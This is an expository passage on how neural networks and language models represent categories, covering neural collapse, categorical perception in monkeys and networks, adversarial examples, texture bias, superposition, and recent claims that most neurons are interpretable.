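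*Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) helps explain why the data affects the arrangement before the labels do. The researchers trained small transformers on artificial languages, the simplest of which had two colours and four shapes. An input might contain the tokens for "dark red" and "small circle" plus a unique number, and the correct output was the single label "red circle". The labels didn't indicate that "red circle" had more in common with "red square" than with "blue star". Early in training, however, the similarity between two inputs' vectors closely followed the number of attributes they shared. By 10,000 epochs the vectors had moved towards even spacing. The largest models went furthest in both phases, so a shortage of dimensions can't have caused the early grouping.

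Zhao and colleagues reproduced this sequence in a simpler model that adds up one vector per input token and rescales the sum to a fixed length. Inputs that share a token therefore share part of their vector, so adjusting the vector for "dark red" moves every input that contains it, whatever the label. Lowering the loss further requires the model to distinguish labels that share a colour, which eventually removes the grouping.

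The leftover structure in Yang and colleagues' experiment appeared in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, and it was stronger for some learning rates and amounts of weight decay than for others. It also depended on how different the merged classes were. When Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the natural groupings of CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, they found that within one group, bicycles and motorcycles were mixed together, while buses and trains stood apart from them. Classes in random groupings stayed much better separated, as Nguyen and Kornblith also found. A network trained on a single label for cats and dogs would therefore probably keep less of the difference between them than the network in Yang and colleagues' experiment kept between cats and ships.

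If a representation has to affect what the network does, it is also doubtful whether the last layer represents the difference between cats and ships. A second classifier can detect the difference, but the network's own final step gives cats and ships the same label.

### New photographs and new tasks

Papyan and colleagues measured how clusters shrink on training photographs. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) compared training and test photographs in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the spread within classes fell towards zero for the training photographs but stayed well above zero for the test photographs. The test clusters did not collapse in any other combination of network and image collection they tried. They also looked for a weaker form of collapse, in which each test photograph lands on one of ten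 points but sometimes on the wrong one, and did not find it.

Full collapse on new photographs is implausible. It would require a network trained on only ten photographs to send every future cat to the cat point and every future dog to the dog point, and so to classify as well as any method could.

This is consistent with the finding that decisions on test photographs follow the nearest-average rule. The vector of a cat in a new photograph can lie some way from the cat average and still be closer to it than to any other class's average. So for new photographs, the last layer looks more like a set of regions with prototypes than a set of fixed codes.

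Papyan and colleagues argued that collapse brings practical benefits, including better accuracy on new photographs. Test accuracy rose by a median of only 0.35 percentage points between the point where training error reached zero and the end of training. On ImageNet, two of the three networks got worse, and DenseNet's accuracy fell from 65.0 to 62.4 percent.

Collapse may make a network less able to learn new tasks. Hui and colleagues trained a network to sort eight of the CIFAR-10 classes into two groups, animals and objects, and saved copies at different stages. They then retrained each copy to distinguish all eight classes. The more collapsed a copy was, the lower its accuracy after retraining. Chou and colleagues likewise found that features with more remaining variation usually transfer better. The 93 percent accuracy in the merged-label experiment shows that collapse need not erase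 all the information that distinguishes merged classes, at least when those classes look very different.

Classes also have to stay in the training data to remain evenly spaced. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, trained ResNets and vision transformers on one set of classes after another. Soon after a class dropped out of training, its average vector had almost no component left along the directions that separated the current classes, and in this respect it resembled a class the network had never seen. Mixing in stored photographs of the old classes, in balanced proportions, preserved the even spacing.

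### When every word is a class

A language model that predicts the next token is a classifier with one class for every token in its vocabulary. The class "cat" consists of all the contexts that "cat" follows, such as "she stroked her purring", not every sentence about cats. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) looked for neural collapse in 230 small language models trained on simple children's stories, a setting that meets none of the usual conditions for it.

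First, there were too many classes for exact even spacing. On a sheet of paper, at most three points can all be the same distance from one another, and in $d$ dimensions at most $d+1$ can. The models had to distinguish 29,233 tokens with between 64 and 1,024 dimensions. Token frequencies were also very uneven, with an average of about 16,000 examples per token and a standard deviation of over 32,000. Contexts were ambiguous too, so the loss couldn't approach zero. More than half of the text sequences began with "Once upon a time", and a comma came next in only about three-quarters of these, so no model could predict the next token with certainty. Finally, language models usually make only a few passes through their training text.

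Wu and Papyan found that some parts of collapse nevertheless developed as models grew and trained for longer. The class averages spread more uniformly over a sphere, and decisions agreed more often with the nearest-average rule. But the output weights did not line up with the class averages, and the cosines between classes varied more in larger models, which suggests that some pairs of tokens stayed much closer than others.

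They also reported a large fall in the spread within classes, but their measure makes this hard to interpret. It divides the spread within two classes twice by the squared distance between the class averages. If all the vectors in a model doubled in length, the measure would fall to a quarter even though the arrangement hadn't changed. The vectors did get longer in wider models and with more training. Abrahao found that the same kind of measure had created a false trend in an earlier version of his study.

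The newer study uses shares of the total variance, which don't depend on length. Abrahao analysed the next-to-last layer of 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families and sorted the tokens into ten broad groups. In 13 of the models, 79 to 91 percent of the variance was among contexts that come before the same token. This share would have been close to zero if the classes had collapsed. Differences between the broad groups accounted for only 4 to 12 percent. The shares showed no consistent trend with model size, though the largest model had about 100 times as many parameters as the smallest.

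Language models also have a reason not to collapse. Suppose that the next word is either "cat" or "dog". After "the animal that purred was a", the model should favour "cat", and after "the animal that barked was a" it should favour "dog". If both contexts had the same vector, the model would have to give the same probabilities in both. Abrahao turned this into a minimum for the spread, proved for a choice between two tokens:

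$$D\ \ge\ \frac{16\,\bar q(1-\bar q)}{R^2}\,I$$

The spread $D$ is the average squared distance of the context vectors from their mean, and $\bar q$ is the average probability of "cat". $I$ is how much information the context gives about which word comes next, and $R$ is an upper limit on the length of the difference between the two words' output weights. If the probability of "cat" is 0.9 in half of the contexts and 0.1 in the other half, $\bar q$ is 0.5 and $I$ is about 0.37. With $R$ equal to 1, the spread must be at least 1.47. The model would actually need a spread of about 4.8, so the bound is loose. Abrahao measured the part of the spread that the proof directly concerns for 286 pairs of tokens in four real models, and it was always above the minimum, typically by a factor of 21.

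Broad groups of tokens become more distinct early in training and then less distinct. In Pythia models, their share of the variance rose to between 15 and 21 percent within the first thousand steps, then fell to between 5 and 7 percent by the middle of training. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in their artificial languages, but in four of the six Pythia model sizes the share later grew again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. Completely even spacing would also have erased any layout that puts "dog" nearer to "mammal" and "animal" than to "truck".

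### Which layers behave like labels

Even when a network collapses, the change is concentrated near its output. In a preliminary test on handwritten digits, Hui and colleagues found that the last of three hidden layers collapsed earliest and most, while the first collapsed least. Zhao and colleagues found that categories were generally most evenly spaced near the output of their transformers, while grouping by shared attributes could remain visible in earlier layers.

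The label-like description therefore fits best in the last layer of a classifier trained almost to zero loss on a limited number of equally common, consistently labelled classes. A CIFAR-10 classifier can meet these conditions for cats and dogs, though the fit is much closer for training photographs than for new ones. A language model choosing between the words "cat" and "dog" doesn't meet them, because it has to track the context that makes one word more likely than the other.

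## What lies between a cat and a dog

Most photographs in a training set show obvious cats or dogs. Discrete and graded categories differ mainly for animals that are hard to place, and researchers can create images of such animals by blending a cat with a dog in small steps. The network's response should jump once across the blends if the category is discrete, and change by a similar amount at every step if it is graded.

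### Monkeys that learned cats and dogs

Freedman, Riesenhuber, Poggio and Miller ran this test on two monkeys and reported it briefly in *Categorical representation of visual stimuli in the primate prefrontal cortex* (2001). Freedman, Riesenhuber and colleagues gave a longer account in *Visual Categorization and the Primate Prefrontal Cortex* (2002). They started with three computer-generated cats and three dogs, and used software to blend them in any proportion. A blend counted as a cat if it was more than half cat. Neighbouring blends were about equally similar throughout the sequence, including across the boundary between cats and dogs.

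In each trial, a monkey saw one animal for 0.6 seconds, waited one second, and then saw another. It had to release a lever if both belonged to the same category. Releasing the lever meant "same", not "cat", so neurons that distinguished cats from dogs during the wait could not simply have been preparing a movement. The monkeys were right about 90 percent of the time even when the first animal was a 60:40 blend. They still scored above 80 percent when the researchers removed the head or the tail from the pictures, so they weren't relying on a single feature.

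The researchers recorded from 395 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region that helps to control voluntary behaviour. Of these, 96 responded differently to cats and dogs overall. Some fired at almost the same rate for a pure dog and a 60 percent dog, but at a clearly different rate for a 60 percent cat. To measure this, Freedman and colleagues gave each neuron an index:

$$\frac{B-W}{B+W}$$

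$B$ is the change in firing rate between a 60 percent cat and a 60 percent dog, and $W$ is the average change between neighbouring blends on the same side of the boundary. The blends in each comparison differ by 20 percentage points. A neuron whose rate rises by 2 spikes per second at every step scores 0, while one whose rate changes by 9 at the boundary and by 1 elsewhere scores 0.8.

Among neurons that distinguished between the pictures, the average index was 0.09 around the time the picture was visible and 0.16 during the wait. For a single neuron, an index of 0.16 means that the step across the boundary is about 1.4 times as large as the other steps. The average neuron was therefore far from an on/off switch, though a few neurons came close. Averaging over time also hid some stronger signals.

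One monkey then learned to sort the same pictures into three new categories, each built around one cat and one dog. Freedman and colleagues then recorded from 103 neurons. They found tuning to the new boundaries but could no longer detect tuning to the old boundary between cats and dogs. The jump therefore depended on which categories the monkey had learned.

*Task Dependence of Visual and Category Representations* (McKee, Riesenhuber and colleagues, 2014) compared neurons in the prefrontal cortex with neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a visual area directly connected to it. The study used some of the same group's earlier recordings. During the task, the average index was 0.063 in the prefrontal cortex and 0.013 in the temporal cortex, where it was not significantly different from zero. When the monkeys only had to look at the pictures, the prefrontal tuning disappeared too.

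Even so, a linear classifier could read the category from either area, with or without the task. McKee and colleagues explain that a neuron whose firing rises steadily from pure cat to pure dog scores about zero on the index, but its firing rate still indicates which animal is on the screen. Temporal neurons seem to represent the category in this graded way. *Differences in category information processing between areas TEO and TE* reports that few temporal neurons responded only to cats or only to dogs, and that category training did not noticeably change their share.

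The graded representation also matters for behaviour. *Perceptual processing in the ventral visual stream requires area TE* compared intact monkeys with monkeys that had lost either area TE, part of the inferior temporal cortex, or the neighbouring rhinal cortex. Only the loss of area TE impaired classification of cat and dog blends.

Experiments on people provide similar evidence for the typicality effects that Rosch described. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, people who had learned categories of birds classified a blend faster and more accurately the closer it was to a prototype. Activity in the right fusiform gyrus, part of the human visual system, also rose as blends got closer to the prototype. If the brain represented each bird only as a member or a non-member, these gradual differences within a category would not appear.

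### Why sensitivity peaks near a boundary

Psychologists use the term categorical perception for a related effect. People more easily tell two stimuli apart when they belong to different categories than when they differ by the same amount but belong to the same category. English speakers, for example, distinguish a "ba" from a "da" better than they distinguish two equally different versions of "ba".

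Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, explain why training a classifier should produce this effect. They use Fisher information, which measures how much a small change in an input changes a probability distribution. Let $x$ be the position of an animal on a line from cat to dog, and $P(x)$ the probability that an animal at that position is a dog. The categorical Fisher information is

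$$F_{\text{cat}}(x)=\frac{P'(x)^2}{P(x)\,(1-P(x))}$$

where $P'(x)$ is the slope of the probability. Suppose that each unit of $x$ adds 1 to the logarithm of the odds that the animal is a dog. The formula then simplifies to $P(1-P)$. This is 0.25 at the boundary, 0.09 where the animal is 90 percent likely to be a dog, and about 0.01 where it is 99 percent likely. Making an obvious dog slightly more dog-like hardly changes the chance that it is a dog, but the same change to an ambiguous animal matters a lot.

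A second quantity, the neural Fisher information $F_{\text{code}}(x)$, measures how much a layer's activity changes, relative to its noise, when $x$ changes slightly. For a wide layer with weak noise, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal show that the noise destroys the following amount of information about the category:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left\langle \frac{F_{\text{cat}}(x)}{F_{\text{code}}(x)} \right\rangle$$

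The angle brackets stand for an average over all inputs. Suppose that half of the animals lie at the boundary and half at the 99 percent point, and that the layer has a total sensitivity of 2 to divide between the two. An equal split gives a loss of 0.065, while a split of 1.67 at the boundary and 0.33 at the 99 percent point reduces it to 0.045. The best split depends on what limits the layer, but it always gives more sensitivity to places where the category is more uncertain in this sense. Activation space therefore stretches near the boundary and shrinks inside each category.

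The peak need not lie exactly on the boundary. If dogs vary more than cats, it moves a little way towards the dogs.

Categorical perception, though easily mistaken for discreteness, can occur in a continuous space that is stretched near the category boundary. Such a space has room for intermediate animals, and a layer with this geometry separates a 45 percent dog from a 55 percent dog better than it separates two ordinary dogs. A strictly discrete code would have just one activation vector for each side of the boundary. The stretched space approaches such a code only when the stretched part is extremely narrow and the activations change very little outside it.

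### From the first layer to the last

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2020), in *Categorical Perception*, studied a convolutional network trained on 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs, which classified about 95 percent of test photographs correctly. They used a separate image generator to make plausible intermediate animals, because averaging the pixels of two photographs would only superimpose them. Each sequence of images ran from a dog to a cat, then to a second cat, a second dog, and back to the first dog, so it crossed the category boundary twice and included one stretch within each category. At each layer of the network, they measured the distance between the activation vectors for neighbouring images.

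The early layers showed no peak at the boundary between cats and dogs. Their largest change came when a tongue appeared in the animal's mouth, which changes many pixels but has little to do with species. The last convolutional layers still distinguished between animals of the same kind but had a clear peak where cats turned into dogs. In the last hidden layer, the distances were small everywhere except at these crossings. So the category was graded in some of the network's layers and close to discrete in another.

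A larger classifier, VGG-16, showed the same trend on ordinary ImageNet photographs. For each layer, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal compared distances between images in the same category with distances between images in different categories. The two sets of distances became easier to tell apart in deeper layers, but in an untrained copy of the network their separation stayed about the same across layers.

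A layer's sensitivity can peak near a category boundary even if none of its neurons acts as a switch. In their later work on handwritten digits, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal plotted the responses of individual neurons along a sequence that turned a 1 into a 7. Many responses changed smoothly, but they tended to change fastest near the boundary. Together, these gradual changes made the layer most sensitive there.

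### Continuous inputs and yes-or-no answers

The rule "short snout and pointed ears" combines two yes-or-no tests on continuous measurements. In *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025) studied how small networks learn such rules. The networks' inputs were two angles, which could each take any value around a circle. Each angle counted as "true" in one half of its circle and "false" in the other. The networks had to learn logical rules such as AND, where both angles must be true, or XOR, where exactly one must be true.

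The researchers calculated how far each layer's activations moved when an angle changed slightly. In the hidden layer, space stretched wherever either angle crossed from true to false, even where this didn't affect the final answer. In the output layer, it stretched only where the answer changed. The networks first turned each angle into something close to a yes or no, then combined the results. This is good evidence that smooth geometry can carry out a symbolic-looking rule, though the task almost required it, and some of the networks had only four hidden neurons.

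A network with a single hidden layer learned XOR about as well, but it combined the two steps in that layer. Brandon and colleagues also added random errors to the angles during training, which made it uncertain which side of a boundary an input belonged on. The networks then learned a more gradual transition, close to the true probability of each answer. A sharp boundary can therefore reflect clean labels, and a network trained on cats and dogs that people find hard to tell apart should have a softer one.

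### Edges inside language models

Numbers are a convenient continuous scale for testing language models. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, put the numbers from 4 to 20 into ordinary sentences and measured the distances between their activation vectors in six models. In a smooth account, these distances depend on the difference between the numbers' logarithms, so 9 should be slightly closer to 10 than to 8. An account with an extra distance between one-digit and two-digit numbers fitted better in every layer of the main analysis, in all six models. The extra distance was modest at 10 and usually much clearer at 100.

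Temperatures showed no comparable jump at the boundary between "cold" and "hot", although both words presumably appeared many times in the training data. Cacioli argues that the jump at 10 comes from the way numbers are written. Most of the models split "10" into more tokens than "9", but the Llama models use a single token for each and still showed the jump, so the change from one digit to two may be enough to cause it. Three models showed the jump even though they could not reliably classify numbers as having one digit or two. A jump in activation space is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that a model has learned a category in any richer sense.

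Causal interventions give more direct evidence, because they show whether nearby activations have the same effect on the rest of the model. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the activation vectors that two prompts produced after a model's first layer. They moved from one vector to the other in small steps, inserted each intermediate vector into the model, and measured how much the model's final activations changed.

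Moving from the prompt "The house at the end of the street was very" to the same prompt with "in" instead of "very" hardly changed a small Qwen2 model's output at first, then changed it abruptly, then hardly changed it again. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions. Among 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts from English books, the typical jump was sharper in larger models and after more training. In models with random weights, the output changed at an almost constant rate, so training must produce the abrupt changes. The researchers saw similar patterns in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

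A stable region fits both the geometric and symbolic accounts of a category. It is a region of activation space, but the points inside it have nearly the same effect on later layers, much as a word reads the same in two typefaces. Stable regions are much larger than the pieces into which a network's on/off units divide activation space, since hundreds or thousands of those units can switch during a single crossing.

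Whether the regions correspond to meanings is less clear. For prompts that differed only in whether they contained "mist" or "dust", the small model's output changed at a steady rate, which Janiak and colleagues interpret as movement within one region. In larger Qwen2 models, however, the results for similar and dissimilar prompts differed less. The prompts also differed in which word should come next, so an edge between two of them may not separate categories such as cats and dogs. And a vector halfway between two activation vectors may be one that no real sentence produces.

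### What pushes a picture across the boundary

A blend changes everything about an animal at once, so it can't show which properties a network uses to classify the animal. Two experiments from 2019 showed that the image classifiers of the time relied heavily on properties other than the ears, whiskers and snout that people would probably mention.

Tiny, carefully chosen changes to a photograph can make a network label a cat as a dog, although people see no difference. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) asked whether such changes exploit meaningless quirks or real information about the category. They altered each training photograph in CIFAR-10 so that a trained network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, almost all the new labels looked wrong, with cats called dogs and ships called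 frogs.

They trained a new network on this collection and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. It classified 63 percent of them correctly, compared with 95 percent after normal training and 10 percent for guessing. It could not have learned this from the visible animals in the training pictures, because their labels were random. The faint patterns must have carried information that also distinguishes real dogs from real cats. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that networks use these patterns because they predict the label, and that nothing in training favors the features that people notice.

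Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, changed images in ways that anyone could see. In their best-known picture, elephant skin fills the outline of a cat. People call it a cat, but a standard ResNet-50 classified it as an elephant. Across many such pictures, counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96 percent of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22 percent of the time. The same architecture chose the shape 81 percent of the time after training on photographs repainted in the styles of many paintings, so that texture was a poor guide to the label.

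Later models score much closer to people. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues reported in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) that a vision transformer of that size chose the shape 87 percent of the time. In *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023), Jaini, Clark and Geirhos adapted the image generator Imagen for classification and found that it chose the shape 99 percent of the time. So the preference for texture depended on the particular network and its training.

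The test may have been misleading even for the older networks. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that forcing a network to choose between two conflicting cues doesn't measure how much it depends on either. They suppressed one kind of cue at a time and found that convolutional networks depend mostly on local shape, meaning small pieces of outline rather than the whole silhouette. An ear is a local shape, and GoogLeNet's floppy-ear detectors contributed to its label for a Labrador, so it would be wrong to say that networks ignore ears and snouts. But these experiments show that a network's category need not consist only of such parts, even though a person's description of the animal does.

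Adversarial examples are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change a network's answer. They don't settle whether the category is discrete, because a score that changes gradually can also produce them. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the 150,528 numbers in a photograph by a weight of 0.001 or −0.001, adds up the results, and answers "dog" if the total is above zero. A photograph of a cat scores −100. Changing every number by 1 on its scale of 0 to 255, always in the direction that raises the total, adds about 150, so the answer becomes "dog". Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by only about 0.4. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014).

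The texture experiment leaves the same question open. A network could give the finished picture the same label whether it switched abruptly from "cat" to "elephant" as the skin changed or shifted gradually. To tell which happens, a researcher would have to add the elephant skin in small steps and measure the activations at each one, as in the experiments with blended cats and dogs.

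## Whether single neurons stand for categories

A network could give each category its own neuron, so that one neuron is active for dogs and inactive for everything else. This is the simplest arrangement that resembles a set of symbols, and it matches Yudkowsky's diagram with a central unit. A classifier's final scores have this form by design. It is much less clear whether any neurons in earlier layers do, and researchers have changed their minds about it.

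### A circuit for dog heads

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) looked for such neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier also called GoogLeNet. Their paper *Zoom In* described several circuits, which are small groups of neurons and the weights that connect them. One circuit recognises dogs' heads. It has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Negative weights connect the pathways, so evidence for a left-facing head counts against a right-facing one. Both pathways feed through positive weights into the same later neurons, which respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces.

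Suppose a dog facing left scores 8 on the left-facing pathway and 3 on the right-facing pathway, because some of the fur fits both. If each pathway subtracts the other's score and negative results become zero, the results are 5 and 0. A later neuron that adds them gets 5, as it does for the mirror image. But a jumble of eyes, fur and snouts that scores 6 on both pathways ends up with 0. Olah and colleagues pointed out that the network could have learned just to detect such a jumble. They could read from the weights that it had instead learned something close to an either-or rule.

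InceptionV1 had no single neuron for "dog". It had separate neurons for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, and several detectors for floppy ears.

### Two awkward cases

*Zoom In* also described a neuron, number 55 in a late layer called 4e, that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is called polysemantic. Olah and colleagues examined this one with feature visualization, in which an algorithm starts from noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make a neuron more active. Some of the pictures showed eyes and whiskers and others showed shiny car fronts, so they concluded that the neuron was not responding to something cats and cars had in common.

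The other case was a circuit in InceptionV1, in which one neuron detected cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, its signal went to several neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs. The researchers took this to mean that the network was storing "car" as a pattern across the dog neurons, from which later layers could recover it.

In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. If networks do this, a neuron that responds to dogs may also respond to cars, and nobody can tell which a photograph shows without looking at other neurons. Which features share a neuron would also be largely arbitrary. Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons directly and trained sparse autoencoders, additional networks that rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few learned directions.

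### Five features in two neurons

Two neurons can store five features if the features' directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, and the others are 144 degrees apart. A later neuron tests for a feature by multiplying the activation vector by that feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding the products. The table gives these totals for three photographs. The vector for a photograph of two things is the sum of their directions.

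| Feature | Direction | Cat alone | Cat and truck | Cat and dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.31 | 0.19 |
| Truck | (0.31, 0.95) | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.62 |
| Dog | (−0.81, 0.59) | −0.81 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| Flower | (−0.81, −0.59) | −0.81 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| Teapot | (0.31, −0.95) | 0.31 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

If a reading above 0.5 means a feature is present, the network handles the first two photographs correctly. In the first, the readings of 0.31 for "truck" and "teapot" are interference, but too small to matter. In the third, the cat and the dog each add 0.31 to the reading for "truck" and lower each other's reading by 0.81, so the network detects a truck that isn't there and misses both animals. The Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes the same kind of confusion, in which "dog" and "heart" together look like "apple".

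Each neuron in the example is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated categories. The second neuron activates at 0.95 for a truck and 0.59 for a dog.

Superposition works well when features are rare. Five of the ten pairs of features clash as cats and dogs do. If each feature appears independently in one photograph in 100, a clash occurs in only about one in 2,000. Interference also shrinks as the number of neurons grows, because random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. With 768 neurons, the typical interference between two random directions is about 0.04.

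Small networks do learn to store features in this way. Astral Codex Ten recounts that researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained one to store 400 features with 30 neurons. When many features were present at once, the network used separate neurons for as many features as would fit and left out the rest. When features were rarer, it stored them in shared neurons, sometimes arranged as pentagons. But the task allowed only two options, sharing neurons or losing features, and a network trained on photographs or text may have others.

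### The same neurons with better tools

Cammarata has since rejected the interpretation of both cases that he helped to popularise. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay he calls a working hypothesis, he argued that weak tools and an outdated architecture had made InceptionV1 look more tangled than it was. He now works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks.

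On the new reading, the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese-language article about the essay, explains how Cammarata's team reached this conclusion. Photographs of cats and dogs are so common in ImageNet that feature visualization tends to add whiskers and fur to its pictures even when the neuron can activate without them. The team changed the algorithm so that it stayed closer to the activations that real photographs produce. They also looked for the images that suppressed the neuron most. Pointed fox faces, flames and the V-shaped jets of a fireboat activated it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppressed it.

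The flames and jets are better evidence that the neuron responds to a V shape than the cats and cars are. They have nothing to do with cats or cars, so a neuron that had simply merged those two categories would not be expected to respond to them. Cats and cars alone would not be very convincing, because people can easily think of something the two have in common once asked to.

According to 高, the dog neurons in the second case detect things that face the camera and look the same on both sides, such as a dog or a car seen from the front. Cammarata's team traced the signal through later layers and removed parts of the circuit to see what changed. After these neurons, the car's signal continued into circuits for cars and the dog's into circuits for dogs.

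Cammarata adds that nothing in the later layers recovers the car from the combination of dog neurons. This matters because superposition serves no purpose unless a later neuron recovers the feature. In the pentagon example, that neuron has to weight the two activations by 0.31 and 0.95 to recover "truck". Cammarata also writes that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

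If Cammarata is right, the famous neuron represents a shape that many cats share with fireboat jets, so it is even less specific to cats than it seemed before. This interpretation makes the neuron and InceptionV1 easier to understand, but it doesn't show that the network has one neuron per category.

### How one neuron comes to cover several things

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemantic neurons to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts responding to things related to what it already detects, and then to things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the first and last would think they were unrelated.

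A chain of reasonable steps can connect almost anything, such as cats to traffic cones by way of tigers and orange stripes. Researchers who look only at the finished neuron can therefore probably invent this kind of explanation for any mixture of responses. A stronger test is whether each new response that appears during training resembles the existing ones, since superposition gives no reason for it to. Cammarata reports that he has watched neurons grow during training and found this resemblance wherever he looked.

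He also retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with newer architectural features that help deep layers learn. He and his colleagues had found almost no readable neurons in the original network's last layer, but they could easily interpret 99 to 100 percent of those in the retrained network. Versions of the new network that varied in size by a factor of 300 were all broadly readable. The smaller versions had neurons for broader categories, such as one for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds.

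This is expected if networks merge similar things when they run short of neurons. Superposition predicts that they merge things that rarely appear together, whether or not they are similar. A harsher test, which 高 describes, reduced an early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Information could not bypass the layer. All ten neurons were readable, and one had replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

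That test is less decisive than it looks, because curves and circles appear in most photographs, and the toy networks shared neurons between unrelated features mainly when those features were rare. The 300-fold range of sizes is more relevant to cats and dogs, because the last layer represents things that appear in only a small fraction of photographs. It would still help to have people who did not know the theory judge which neurons were readable.

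### What counts as one job

A few years ago, neurons in language models looked even less interpretable than those in image classifiers. Cammarata recalls that in one 2023 study of a small language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for how well a rater could interpret it. The same year, an OpenAI project he started found that only about 1.7 percent of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

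His estimate for Qwen3-32B, a much newer open model, is very different. About 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and his team does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent.

The estimate counts poles because neurons in such models can have negative activations as well as positive ones. Each neuron computes two weighted sums, $g$ and $u$, from the same input, and its activation is

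$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u$$

SiLU is a smooth version of the rule that sets negative numbers to zero. If $g$ is 3 and $u$ is 2, the activation $a$ is about 5.7, and if $u$ is −2, it is about −5.7. The neuron then adds $a$ times a fixed vector $w$ to the token's vector, so its positive and negative activations (its two poles) push that vector in opposite directions and can serve different functions. A neuron with an unrelated function at each pole would therefore count as two single-function poles.

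No fixed rule determines what counts as one job. The most important choice is how weak an activation can be before researchers ignore it. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to stories of other voyages, steam engines and other technology of that era. Researchers who count only its strong activations will find one job, but they may find several if they include the weak ones. His tool used only the text before each activation, so it counted some of this neuron's activations as unrelated to its main job when they came just before the word "boat". Researchers also have to choose whether similar idioms in two languages count as one thing or two.

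When he examined small samples more closely and counted only strong activations, he found that about 97 percent of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He considers any single score a rough guide and included one because early readers wanted a number. The 90 percent figure is also best read as a rough guide. It shows that most neurons in Qwen3-32B look coherent to researchers who use generous but explainable criteria.

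*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises reactions to the essay that MIT Technology Review collected. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, put the share of the best models' inner workings that anyone understands at under 0.01 percent. Hilton's estimate and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, because a short description of every neuron would not explain how hundreds of thousands of them work together.

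### Testing the descriptions

A description of a neuron is more convincing if it predicts something new. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested descriptions of neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to Cammarata's essay. They traced which earlier neurons activated a given neuron and how later neurons used its output, then grouped the results into "modes", each corresponding to one role. One neuron, for example, had a main mode for Colorado and a rare second mode for tornadoes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect.

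AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron, and a second model used it to predict the neuron's behaviour. The second model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. To test whether the descriptions also captured how strongly a neuron fires, the researchers replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73 percent as much of the damage from switching the neuron off as the best such replacement could. The descriptions could also be used to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

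The first of these tests is fairly easy. Few random passages mention Colorado, so even a vague description such as "American states" would do well. Including passages about Utah or Kansas would better test the description's precision. The new text and the simulated activations are stronger evidence because they depend on more of the description's details.

The result may also depend on the texts used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and on prompts designed to make models misbehave. A neuron that responds only to Colorado in ordinary prose might respond to other things in these texts. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

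### What a neuron adds

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic studied what a neuron contributes when it is active. They used the J-lens, a method that estimates which concepts a vector inside the model represents from the average effect of small changes at that point on later layers. In at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

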